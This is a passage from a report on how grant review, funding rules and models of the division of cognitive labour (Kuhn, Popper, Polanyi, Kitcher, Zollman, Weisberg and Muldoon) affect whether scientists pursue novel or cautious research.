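Even that could be partly arithmetic. Two papers that average 10 and 12 citations a year will often swap places by chance, but two that average 1,000 and 1,200 almost never will. Rankings would therefore become steadier as citation counts grew, even if scientists read as widely as ever.

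A field's ideas can change even when its list of most-cited papers doesn't. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and it describes a method for measuring how much protein is in a sample. Biologists who cite it may be using that method to study new questions.

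## Grant panels: how reviewers treat novelty, and what other funding rules change

Critics of the amyloid hypothesis say that reviewers rejected their proposals unfairly, and scientists in other fields often make the same complaint. If they are right, a field may publish cautious work even though its scientists would like to be bolder.

When he ran one of the NIH's institutes, Jon Lorsch told Nautilus that most scientists don't want to be conservative, but that tight funding pushes both applicants and reviewers that way. In a 2014 essay that Nautilus also discusses, four prominent life scientists blamed conservatism on "hypercompetition", which arose as the number of American biomedical researchers grew while the NIH's budget shrank after inflation. But reviewers are scientists too, so a panel may turn down bold proposals because its members share applicants' conservative tastes.

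A panel can also discourage applicants from proposing bold research in the first place. If an applicant has a one-in-six chance of funding with a conventional proposal and a one-in-twelve chance with a bold one, she'll write the conventional one unless winning with the bold one would be worth at least twice as much to her.

### Novel proposals and expert reviewers

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run within a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited proposals on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. Each proposal had a single author, ran to about six pages and mainly set out a hypothesis. The best 12 won $2,500 each, and a second round offered $1 million in seed grants.

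The school received 150 proposals, and 142 of its researchers agreed to evaluate them. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 proposals to each evaluator, who scored their likely impact from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or what anyone else thought of it. About a third of the evaluators had published on endocrine diseases, another third had only written papers with someone who had, and the rest had done neither.

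A librarian labelled each proposal with the subject terms that the National Library of Medicine uses to index articles. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical articles. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, has 66 pairs, so six new pairs would give it a share of 9 per cent. Foster and colleagues had used a similar idea to find new links between chemicals, but here the terms also covered methods and diseases. The researchers measured an evaluator's closeness to a proposal by comparing its terms with those of the evaluator's own papers.

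Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, with a difference of about 0.9 points between the closest and most distant pairings. Boudreau and colleagues had assigned proposals at random, so the difference is very unlikely to come from experts receiving worse proposals. The researchers think experts notice more flaws. If the experts had been trying to hold back competitors, one might expect them to be especially harsh on novel proposals in their own area, and they weren't.

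This finding doesn't support the usual complaint that reviewers favour their own specialism. It suggests that an unconventional proposal could benefit from falling between fields, because its reviewers would know less about it and be more generous.

The most novel proposals scored badly, though. A straight line fitted to the scores puts the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel, after accounting for topic, length and the author's record. The actual decline was less steady, because a little more novelty helped among the less novel proposals, and most of the drop came in the most novel fifth. Reviewers apparently wanted some novelty but not a great deal, roughly the mixture that Uzzi and colleagues found among highly cited papers.

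The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness. Nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty while holding the rest of it constant, and Boudreau and colleagues had the author information they needed for only 689 of the scores. An unusual pair of terms may also be a sign of a confused idea. The researchers accept that very novel proposals might be worth less on average, in which case reviewers were right to mark them down. Only the projects' results could show whether they were worth less.

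Funding novel proposals for the sake of a few great successes could still make sense, but only if reviewers can recognise a long shot. If some reviewers see a likely failure where others see a possible breakthrough, the scores for novel proposals should be more spread out than those for other proposals. They weren't, so the reviewers may not have noticed which proposals had unusually high potential.

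### When reviewers see one another's scores

Many panels discuss proposals before deciding, and reviewers can change their minds after hearing from other members. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, using two further competitions run by an American medical school, one for computational approaches to health problems and the other for research on the microbes that live in the human body. In the two competitions combined, 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals.

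After giving a score, most evaluators saw a range of scores, such as 1–3, that the researchers had made up but attributed to other experts. The evaluators could then revise their own scores. In a small control group that saw no other scores, nobody changed their score.

The table gives the average change in score, on an 8- or 9-point scale, compared with evaluators who saw a range that included their own score.

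| Reviews included | After seeing lower scores | After seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Original score near the middle of the scale | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| As above, comparing each evaluator's reviews with one another | −0.91 | +0.51 |

The much stronger influence of criticism than praise in the first row may partly reflect the evaluators' original scores. Someone who has given the top score can't be shown a higher one, so the evaluators who saw lower scores had tended to be more generous and had more room to come down. Scores near the middle allow a fairer comparison because the researchers could show those evaluators either higher or lower scores. The gap in the second row is small enough that it could be due to chance. It widens again in the third row, which covers only people who reviewed more than one proposal. Criticism probably does have more influence than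 praise, but how much more is quite uncertain.

Lane and colleagues also asked evaluators in the second competition to explain their decisions. Evaluators who had seen lower scores were more likely to discuss the proposal itself, often describing its weaknesses. Those who had seen similar or higher scores more often wrote only that they were confident in their judgement or that others agreed with them.

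Suppose one proposal gets scores of 8, 8, 4 and 4 from four reviewers, and another gets 6 from all four, so both average 6. If the reviewers then see each other's scores and react as in the first row, the 8s fall to 7.24 and the 4s rise to 4.45. The first proposal now averages about 5.85 and ranks below the second. This small difference can decide the result when many proposals are close to the cut-off.

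Lane and colleagues call a decision conservative if it favours a proposal with few weaknesses over one with a better balance of strengths and weaknesses. Such a decision doesn't necessarily favour familiar topics, since a proposal on a familiar topic can also have many weaknesses. The bias would disadvantage novel proposals only if they attracted more criticism, as the most novel ones at the first medical school seem to have done.

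A funder could avoid the problem by averaging the scores that reviewers give before they talk. This would also prevent the first confident speaker from starting a cascade. But a critic on a real panel may have spotted a fatal flaw that everyone else missed, and the others should then lower their scores. Made-up scores can't show how often discussion helps in this way.

### Would scientists fund proposals that divide opinion?

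NIH panels have about twenty members, of whom two to five read a given proposal closely. After a discussion, the members score the proposal and the NIH averages their scores. It then funds proposals in order of average score until the money runs out, departing from that order about 5 per cent of the time. Under this rule, two proposals with the same average rank equally, even if the panel agreed on one and was sharply split on the other.

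In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants to rank real projects for funding, four at a time. The researchers saw each project's title and could read its abstract. They also saw thirty invented reviewer scores for each project, with the average and a measure of the spread.

The participants cared most about the average score, but when two projects had similar averages they tended to prefer the one that had divided the reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower for one more unit of variance, the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. The scores 8, 8, 4 and 4 are each two points from their average of 6, so their variance is 4. By this measure the disagreement was worth 0.4 points, and the participants would have preferred a proposal with these scores to one with four 6s.

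Overall, this preference was only about a tenth as strong as the preference for a high average. An increase of one standard deviation in variance raised a project's chance of selection by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 18 for an increase of one standard deviation in the average. The participants also didn't give bad scores more weight than good ones. Replacing a middling score with the worst possible one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best possible one helped.

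The participants' different jobs may explain why this seems to conflict with the stronger response to criticism in the previous experiments. Lane's evaluators had already given a score when they learned that other experts disagreed, so they may have worried about looking careless. The scientists in the funder's role had no score to defend and no real money to lose. Also, only about 9 per cent of the people contacted finished either of the two studies in the paper, and scientists who like bold research may have been more willing to take part.

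Participants whose own research was closer to a project liked disagreement about it more. Experts may therefore score proposals harshly but be more willing to fund one that their colleagues disagree about.

Carson and colleagues used a second group of 250 scientists to test the claim that tight budgets cause caution. Each chose four of ten projects, then had to drop one because of a budget cut. The dropped project tended to have more divided scores than the three that remained. When the budget instead grew to allow a fifth project, the scientists showed no particular preference for projects with divided scores. The first result fits Lorsch's complaint about tight funding, but the second suggests that larger budgets wouldn't automatically make panels bolder.

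To see what a new rule might change, Carson and colleagues applied their participants' preferences to four sets of scores, including those from Lane's two competitions. About 4 to 6 per cent of funding decisions would have changed, or about 10 per cent using only the preferences of the participants closest to the topic. They point out that a funder could get much of this effect just by using the variance in scores to break ties.

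A rule that rewards disagreement among reviewers would help divisive proposals, but it might do little to help novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about highly novel proposals than about others, though this may not hold elsewhere.

Panel discussion would also weaken the rule. In the split-panel example, the scores after discussion are 7.24, 7.24, 4.45 and 4.45, and their variance is about 1.9 instead of 4. The proposal's bonus falls from 0.4 to about 0.2, which barely makes up for its lower average. So a funder that wanted to reward disagreement would do better to use the scores from before discussion.

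Some foundations have tried a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal even if the others dislike it. In 2023, Carson and colleagues reported that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running an experiment on decision rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder.

### Funding that tolerates failure

Even if panels scored proposals differently, they could still ask scientists to promise results within a few years. Rzhetsky, Evans and their colleagues have suggested that funders support people instead of projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, already does this. It appoints biomedical scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. An ordinary NIH grant supports a specified project for a shorter period, and a scientist with little to show at the end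 may struggle to renew it.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists under the two systems. They followed 73 HHMI investigators appointed in the mid-1990s. Because HHMI chooses people who are already doing extremely well, they compared these investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on the NIH, rather than with all NIH-funded scientists. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of the HHMI investigators before appointment, and then compared how the two groups' output changed.

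The HHMI investigators later published 39 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison group. Their number of papers among the most cited 1 per cent rose by 96 per cent. The subject terms on their papers also suggested that they had moved into new areas.

HHMI investigators also published 35 per cent more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers that did worse, allowing for their age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The researchers took this as a sign that the appointment had led investigators to take more risks. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to have a run of success, one would expect more hits but not more flops.

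That argument is weaker than it looks, because the investigators published more papers overall. If someone used to write 100 papers, including 10 flops and 2 big hits, the estimated changes would give 139 papers, 13.5 flops and 3.9 hits. The share of flops would fall slightly, from 10 per cent to 9.7, while the share of hits would rise from 2 per cent to 2.8. The scientists may have taken good risks, but they may also have been better scientists or had more resources.

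Selection is therefore still a worry. Weighting can make two groups look alike in their publications and prizes, but HHMI's reviewers may have seen promise that no database recorded, such as an exciting unpublished result from a candidate's laboratory. The move into new areas is harder to explain this way, though a scientist with an exciting result might have moved into a new area anyway.

The appointment also brought generous funding and considerable prestige. Even if the appointment caused the whole improvement, the comparison can't show how much was due to the tolerance of failure. That matters to other funders because being more patient costs much less than doubling every laboratory's budget.

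Patience may also work better for people like these than for scientists in general. Gross and Bergstrom's model implies that forgiving failure can also reward laziness. HHMI can be forgiving because it appoints people who have already shown how hard they work. A funder that offered the same terms to everyone might end up supporting some scientists who do little work.

### What scientists say they would do

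In spring 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, set up Fast Grants to fund COVID-19 scientists quickly. They later surveyed the recipients about their usual funding. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), a Marginal Revolution post, quotes the founders' account of the results. In the survey, 78 per cent of recipients said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, and 57 per cent said they spent more than a quarter of their working time on grant applications.

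The question was about money these scientists already had, so a wish for bigger budgets can't explain their answers. Their answers suggest that many good scientists aren't working on the research problems they would choose for themselves.

But only about 80 people answered, and all of them had won money from a scheme that promised less bureaucracy, so they had an obvious reason to criticise the usual system. People are also poor judges of what they would do in circumstances they have never experienced. And a scientist who changed topic wouldn't necessarily choose a more unusual one. Some theoretical physicists with free use of their money in December 2015 would presumably have spent it on the 750 GeV particle, which was a popular topic at the time.

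A larger survey of academic researchers found much less evidence that they would pursue more ambitious work if funding allowed. Respondents said how a hypothetical grant, with its size and length varied at random, would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on researchers without tenure, perhaps because they could lose their jobs before the grant ended. Overall, the grant's design made little difference. Respondents were also very reluctant to give up money for a longer grant.

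Both surveys could be right. A laboratory often depends on several grants, and its members still need publications to get jobs, so one generous grant may change very little. The Fast Grants question was about removing the restrictions on all of a scientist's funding. If that is why the answers differ, a funder that changes its rules while other funders keep theirs should expect a disappointing result. That would also help explain why the NIH's exploratory grants did so little to change which genes scientists study.

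### Drawing lots

Some funders now choose proposals partly at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and may approve a few outstanding ones. The funder then draws lots among the rest. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. The Swiss National Science Foundation allows its panels to draw lots when they can't decide between proposals of similar quality, and the British Academy began a lottery trial for its small grants in 2022.

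The case for a lottery starts from how little reviewers agree. In Boudreau's competition, differences between proposals accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences in how generous evaluators were accounted for 19 per cent. Neither explained most of the variation. If one proposal were really half a point better than another, and each went to three different evaluators as inconsistent as these, the better proposal would score higher only about 61 per cent of the time. Drawing lots between two such proposals near the cut-off would lose little accuracy and could save reviewers hours of argument.

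A lottery can also protect novel proposals, but only those that reviewers rank high enough to enter the draw. Suppose a funder has 100 applications and money for 20. It funds the top 10, then draws the other 10 winners from the next 30. If reviewers' dislike of novelty pushes a bold proposal from 18th place to 28th, it still has a one-in-three chance of funding, whereas a strict ranking would reject it. If their dislike pushes it down to 45th, it misses the draw. The funder could draw from a wider group, but then it would also fund more weak proposals.

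Over time, the lottery might have a larger effect on what people submit. Under a strict ranking, an applicant with a decent but unusual idea has good reason to tone it down. If every competent proposal has the same chance, she has less reason to. But she would still have to judge what the same reviewers would consider competent, and she may want a safe project anyway to help her get her next job.

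To learn whether lotteries lead to more novel research, a funder would need to compare the applications and results of a lottery scheme with those of similar schemes that rank every proposal. Lotteries could be popular with applicants and reduce reviewers' workload without making research more novel. The comparison would take years, because a project may need three or four years to produce papers and novel papers can take longer than others to be recognized.

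Lotteries are very useful for research on funding itself, because the winners and losers differ only by luck. A funder could use one to test the HHMI approach. It would pick 200 scientists who met its standard, draw lots to give half of them seven years of support with few conditions, and give the others the same annual sum through ordinary grants. After ten or fifteen years, any large difference in the questions the two groups chose would have to come from the terms of the funding, not from the funder's talent for spotting future stars.

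### If better rules could make scientists bolder

If such a trial showed a large effect, the record of cautious research would be much weaker evidence about scientists' own preferences. Biomedical chemists who returned to familiar pairs of molecules for decades might have been capable of choosing differently. We would then have to judge scientists' ability to set an agenda partly by their choices under secure funding, and the published literature contains few examples of those.

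It would also weaken one of Kitano's arguments for letting machines choose topics, which is that social pressures hold human scientists back. If funders could relieve most of that pressure, they could get some of the same benefit from the scientists they already support. An AI system whose ideas needed approval from an ordinary panel would also face much the same penalty for novelty as a person.

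Funding rules couldn't remove every cause of caution, however. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the low scores for novel proposals to the difficulty of judging ideas that go beyond existing knowledge. Funders can give reviewers less power, but scientists face the same difficulty when they choose their own projects.

A funder that made scientists bolder would still need to find out whether they were making more discoveries. It could fund a random sample of the highly novel proposals its panels had rejected and compare the results with those of proposals that were only just accepted. If the rejected projects did clearly worse, even after fifteen years and counting the rare great successes, the panels would have been right to turn most of them down.

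## Kuhn's defence of incremental research, and models of how scientists should divide their effort

Grant panels that reject very novel proposals may be avoiding projects that aren't worth funding. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, made the best-known argument that scientists should mostly work within an established framework. He presented it in a 1959 lecture, "The Essential Tension", and in his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Philosophers have since used mathematical models to study how many scientists should work on each of several rival approaches.

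### Why Kuhn defended puzzle-solving

Kuhn called an accepted theory, together with its standard methods and model solutions, a "paradigm". In normal science, researchers assume that the paradigm is right and use it to solve puzzles, such as calculating an orbit more precisely or extending a theory to a new material. If they fail to solve a puzzle, their colleagues doubt their skill before doubting the theory.

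Kuhn thought this arrangement had two advantages. Scientists who don't have to keep defending their basic assumptions can study nature in far more detail. That detail also helps them find where the theory fails, because they need a precise prediction and a precise measurement to notice a small mismatch. In a passage from the 1959 lecture, reproduced on the website Art & Organism, Kuhn claims, paradoxically, that work within a deep tradition is the best source of "tradition-shattering novelties".

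An example with invented numbers shows how failed attempts to solve a puzzle can become evidence against a theory. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a discrepancy is the theory's fault. If it isn't, good scientists have a 70 per cent chance of clearing it up in any decade. After one decade without success, the chance that the theory is at fault is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.15.

After three such decades it is about 66 per cent. Scientists who abandoned the theory at the first sign of trouble would not have collected this evidence.

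If Kuhn is right, a preference for questions close to what is already known often isn't conservatism as defined earlier, because those questions have the higher expected value. But he was defending work that takes a theory for granted, which need not be on a popular subject. A biologist who studies an obscure gene with standard methods is doing normal science as much as one who studies TP53. Kuhn's argument therefore doesn't justify leaving thousands of genes unstudied.

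### The Moon and Mercury

One of Kuhn's examples is the orbit of the Moon. The Moon's perigee, the point where it comes closest to the Earth, gradually moves around the Earth. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, mathematicians using his law of gravity could derive only half the motion that astronomers observed. Some people proposed changing the law. In 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the law didn't need changing and that mathematicians had applied it wrongly.

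Mercury's orbit had a similar problem. Its closest point to the Sun moves slightly faster than Newton's law predicts, and astronomers knew this for decades without seriously doubting the law. This time the law was wrong, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the difference in 1915.

Astronomers could not have told these cases apart from the size or age of the discrepancy alone. The Moon's was much larger, and Europe's best mathematicians had failed to explain it for two generations. With the invented numbers above, six decades of failure would have made it almost 99 per cent likely that Newton's law was wrong. The calculation gives the wrong answer because it assumes a 70 per cent chance of success per decade, and the mathematics was much harder than that.

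Kuhn could reply that waiting did little harm even in Mercury's case. According to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the discrepancy played no part in the crisis that led to relativity, so astronomers who gave up Newton's law because of it would have had no better theory to replace it. He also pointed out that a scientist who stops to examine every anomaly will rarely get anything important done.

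The Moon's case only partly supports patience, because Clairaut himself had proposed a change to Newton's law a few years before he found the error. Astronomy benefited from having most people rely on the law while a few were willing to question it. Two orbits are also too few to show how often patience succeeds. Kuhn believed that most claims that a theory has broken down turn out to be wrong, which is plausible, but he didn't count them.

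### Popper's reply

Karl Popper thought that science advances through bold conjectures and severe attempts to refute them. He accepted that normal science exists but found it alarming. His essay "Normal Science and its Dangers" appeared with Kuhn's reply in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a 1970 collection edited by Lakatos and Musgrave. Popper described the normal scientist as "a person one ought to be sorry for", a victim of dogmatic teaching who applies techniques without asking why they work. In Popper's account, normal scientists accept a revolutionary theory only when nearly everyone else is ready to, which is close to what this report calls herding.

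Popper also disputed Kuhn's account of the history. He thought the pattern of one ruling theory at a time fits astronomy fairly well, but that rival theories of matter had competed fruitfully since antiquity. He added that even descriptive botanists, who hardly seem revolutionary, keep meeting real problems about why plants grow where they do, which lead them to experiment.

Popper and Kuhn were closer than this suggests. Popper agreed that science needs some dogmatism, since people who give in to criticism too easily never discover how strong their theories are. Kuhn agreed that revolutions are the most important episodes in science. He said they disagreed about strategy. Popper wanted scientists to look for weak points constantly, whereas Kuhn wanted most of them to wait until something had gone persistently wrong.

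Kuhn's best argument compared physics with philosophy and the arts. Philosophers and artists constantly criticise their traditions and try to start afresh, yet their fields don't show the steady progress of physics. The comparison is suggestive, but physics differs from philosophy in many other ways, above all in how easily physicists can test their ideas. Kuhn accepted that testability was necessary for progress but denied that it was enough, because chemists before the mid-eighteenth century could also test their ideas and still made little clear progress.

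Kuhn also limited his advice to mature sciences. A field qualifies only if its theory makes concrete predictions, succeeds consistently for some class of phenomena, explains why its methods work and how to improve them, and leaves difficult work to do. In other fields, he thought the constant criticism Popper recommended was the best strategy available. This makes it hard to use Kuhn to defend the long dominance of the amyloid hypothesis in Alzheimer's research. The hypothesis explains why certain mutations cause the disease, but for decades it produced no consistent success in treating it, so by Kuhn's conditions researchers probably should have been arguing about fundamentals.

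The historian L. Pearce Williams, writing in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, thought that neither Kuhn nor Popper had enough evidence. He gave the example of Michael Faraday, whose published papers on electricity in the 1830s look like step-by-step puzzle-solving. Faraday's diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force since 1821. If such cases are common, studies that count published papers, including Foster and colleagues' attempt to measure the essential tension in chemistry, will misclassify some radicals as normal scientists.

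### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Kuhn and Popper mostly discussed how a scientist should treat a theory, while the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was more concerned with who should choose the problems. Polanyi (1962) argued in *The Republic of Science* that scientists coordinate their work best when each chooses problems freely, taking account of what the others have published.

He imagined a group of people trying to finish an enormous jigsaw puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces equally and sending everyone to separate rooms would be useless, because few of the pieces in any one room would fit together. Giving each person a full set would be little better than having one person do it. The group does best if everyone works on the same puzzle where the others can see, so that each new piece shows someone else what to try next. If a manager told them all where to look, the group would be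 only as intelligent as the manager.

Polanyi compared this to a market, with scientists adjusting to published results as buyers and sellers adjust to one another through prices. He thought each scientist should pick a problem hard enough to use their full abilities but not so hard that the effort is wasted.

The freedom Polanyi argued for was limited, because scientists also judge one another's work. They expect it to be plausible and valuable, which encourages conformity, and original, which encourages dissent. Kuhn described much the same tension. Polanyi was quite comfortable with the conformity. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments suggesting that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave up astonishing amounts of energy. Other physicists couldn't find a mistake, but they didn't believe the result and ignored it, apparently without missing anything.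 Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good unorthodox work in this way, but he thought the need to keep out cranks justified it.

The jigsaw analogy is a good argument against central planning, since no planner knows what every specialist knows. But it leaves out two problems described earlier in this report. People doing a jigsaw can see whether a piece fits, whereas scientists often have to guess from what others are doing, so one mistake can start a cascade. The helpers also don't mind who places which piece. If they competed for credit, and placing a piece of a face earned more than placing a piece of sky, too many would work on the faces.

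Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that how well a community spreads its effort depends on institutions inside and outside science, and not only on an invisible hand.

### Ten scientists and two methods

Kuhn also wrote, in his answer to Popper, that if nobody can be sure which theory is right, it may be vital for scientists to choose different ones, so that the community spreads its risk. In a footnote he considered calculating each theory's probability and assigning a fraction of the profession to each, but he thought the idea was absurd.

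Twenty years later Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, took up almost exactly this idea. He imagined that on 23 April 1787 an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reduced the evidential support for the old phlogiston theory of burning from 51 per cent to 49. If every chemist had followed the evidence, they would all have worked on phlogiston in the morning and on Lavoisier's theory soon afterwards. Each chemist would have behaved rationally, but anyone in charge of the whole community would have wanted some of them working on each theory. Kitcher also thought geology benefited because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the case against it seemed overwhelming.

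A simplified version of his model has ten scientists and two methods for solving a problem. Method A has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one and method B has a 30 per cent chance. The wrong method never works. If n scientists use the right method, at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. So with n people on A and the rest on B, the community's chance of success is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰⁻ⁿ).

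Scientists who care only about using the method most likely to be right will all choose A. Suppose instead that they want credit, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize. The last two columns give each person's chance of winning it.

| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Community's chance of success | Chance of the prize for each person on A | Chance of the prize for each person on B |
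|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.680 | 0.068 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.075 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.813 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.839 | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.846 | 0.103 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.832 | 0.116 | 0.050 |

When everyone uses A, one person can raise their chance of the prize from 0.068 to 0.090 by switching to B. A second person then gains slightly by following, from 0.075 to 0.077. A third would lower their chance from 0.082 to 0.066 by switching, so the scientists settle with eight using A and two using B. By acting selfishly, they have raised the community's chance of success from 0.68 to 0.81, but a split of six and four would have raised it to 0.85.

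The third person stays on A because the prize doesn't reflect how much each person contributes. With eight people on A, losing one would lower the community's chance of success by only 0.017, and an extra person on B would raise it by 0.044. But the eighth person on A has the same chance of the prize as the other seven. If scientists were rewarded for how much each of them raised the community's chance of success, they would settle at six and four, but in practice nobody could measure each person's contribution.

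Kitcher concluded that ambition, stubbornness and even national loyalty can help a community by keeping people on less promising approaches. But honest disagreement would also do this. If four of the ten scientists thought the evidence favoured method B, the community would reach the best split without anyone caring about the prize.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The best split depends heavily on how difficult the problem is. Kitcher considered methods whose chance of success with n people is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance if it had unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. With N scientists in total, the best number on A is

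N/2 + ln(p_A / p_B) / (2k).

In the example above, k is about 0.36, so the formula gives about 6.2. If the problem were so hard that each scientist on the right method had only a 1 per cent chance of solving it, instead of 30, all ten should choose A, because moving one to B would lower the community's chance from 6.7 to 6.4 per cent. Concentrating people on the favourite can therefore be the best policy when a field has few of them for a hard problem, but once it has plenty, the next person on the favourite adds very little and more of them should work on something else.

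Credit-seekers do well when there are many of them. A hundred facing the original problem would settle with about 70 working on A and 30 on B. The formula gives 51 and 49, but either split would make success almost certain.

The good result for ten credit-seekers also depends on how accurately they judge the methods. If they all believed that A was 80 per cent likely to be right, a lone scientist on B would expect a 0.06 chance of the prize, against 0.078 for staying on A. Nobody would switch, and the community's real chance of success would fall back to 0.68. Modest shared overconfidence would therefore remove the whole benefit of competing for credit.

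Kitcher himself found another way credit-seeking can fail. Some methods achieve almost nothing until a critical mass of people works on them. In one version of his model, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose there are 100 scientists, methods A and B have the same 70 and 30 per cent chances, and each needs 20 people to reach its full potential. If everyone works on A, each scientist has a 0.007 chance of the prize. Someone who left for B alone would have a chance of about 0.002, so nobody leaves. But if the head of a laboratory moved a group of ten to B, each of them would have a chance of 0.015. Kitcher concluded that some autocracy in laboratories can make a community more flexible.

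Grants for single investigators may be a poor way to start an alternative of this kind. A funder that wanted to test a rival to the amyloid hypothesis fairly might have to pay for several groups at once.

In 2003 Michael Strevens used a similar approach to defend the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Suppose method A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and method B 40 per cent, their successes are independent, and A always finishes first when both succeed. Society then needs B's result only when B succeeds and A fails, which happens 8 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.2). Rewarding every success would give the B scientists credit 40 per cent of the time and attract too many people to B. Rewarding only the first success gives them credit 8 per cent of the time, which matches how often their result is useful.

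This assumes that a second discovery is worthless. That is reasonable for the structure of DNA but less so for a drug, since a second drug may help patients who can't take the first. On a project page called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models can't support the claim that the priority rule produces the best division of labour.

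### Keeping a minority view alive

In these models, the scientists already know how promising each method is. Kevin Zollman's 2010 paper on "transient diversity" modelled scientists who have to find out. They choose between methods, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and then choose again. Zollman found that a community in which everyone sees everyone else's results can reach agreement faster but is more likely to agree on the wrong method. An early run of bad luck can persuade everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake.

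Suppose a new treatment works for 60 per cent of patients and the standard one for 50, but doctors don't yet know this. If a hospital tries the new treatment on five patients, there is a 32 per cent chance that it works for two or fewer. If every hospital hears of such a result and gives up on the new treatment, none will learn that it is better. If three hospitals each try it on five patients before hearing from the others, the chance that all three get such a poor result is about 3 per cent.

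Zollman's main historical example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in stomach tissue, and most researchers lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

Limiting communication also makes scientists slower to abandon treatments that really are worse. Zollman found that stubbornness could preserve diversity too, because scientists who begin with strong opinions will keep testing their favourite method after a few bad results. But if they are very stubborn and also communicate little, the community may never agree.

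Zollman's scientists give up too early because they share results, so it can be good advice to limit sharing at first and publish failed experiments later. In the hospital example, the danger comes from treating results from five patients as conclusive. If all three hospitals finish their trials and then publish everything, doctors have results from 15 patients and can decide much better. A funder could get most of the benefit without secrecy by committing money to several independent trials in advance.

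The survey *Diversity and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2013) discusses Zollman's work and the models of Kitcher, Strevens, and Weisberg and Muldoon. Weisberg and Muldoon's model treats research as exploration.

### Followers and mavericks

Scientists often don't know what the possible approaches are until they have explored a subject. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents this with a simulation of scientists wandering over a map. Each of the map's 10,201 squares stands for an approach to a research topic, which is a particular combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The height of a square represents how significant that approach's results would be. Most of the map is flat, with two hills, and the scientists start on the flat parts without knowing where the hills are.

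Some of the simulated scientists, called controls, ignore one another. They keep walking while the ground rises and turn in a random direction if it falls. In 95 of 100 runs, ten controls found both summits, but they often took thousands of steps.

Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to one that somebody has already visited if it is higher than their own. If there isn't one, they try an unvisited square. Groups of ten followers never found both summits, and even groups of 200 found both in only 12 per cent of runs. Most of those who started far from the hills ended up circling along their own tracks or one another's. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured progress as the share of the significant squares that anybody had visited. Four hundred followers reached 17 per cent and then got stuck, whereas 400 controls reached 24 per cent after 500 steps and 69 per cent after 10,000.

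Mavericks avoid squares that others have visited, and they vastly outperformed both other groups. Adding some mavericks to a population of followers also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of mavericks and followers would be ideal in many areas of research.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) dispute both conclusions in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*. They argue that deliberately seeking new approaches is not necessarily the best strategy, and that errors in the earlier study undermine its case for mixing strategies.

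Even without these errors, the simulation would be weak evidence for mavericks. It measures progress by how many significant squares a community visits, so people who avoid visited squares have a built-in advantage. Rzhetsky and colleagues' measure of efficiency in chemistry had a similar bias, because it gave no credit for studying a known link again. The simulation also ignores the time and money that research takes. A scientist can visit a new square as easily as an old one, while a real biologist who takes up a new gene may spend a year making antibodies. If trying a new approach cost ten times as much as extending an old one, mavericks would visit far fewer squares with the same money.

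The followers aren't very realistic either. They follow tracks across flat ground where nobody has found anything, whereas real scientists usually follow others because those others seem to have found something. Weisberg and Muldoon call their model very idealised and warn against drawing quantitative conclusions from it.

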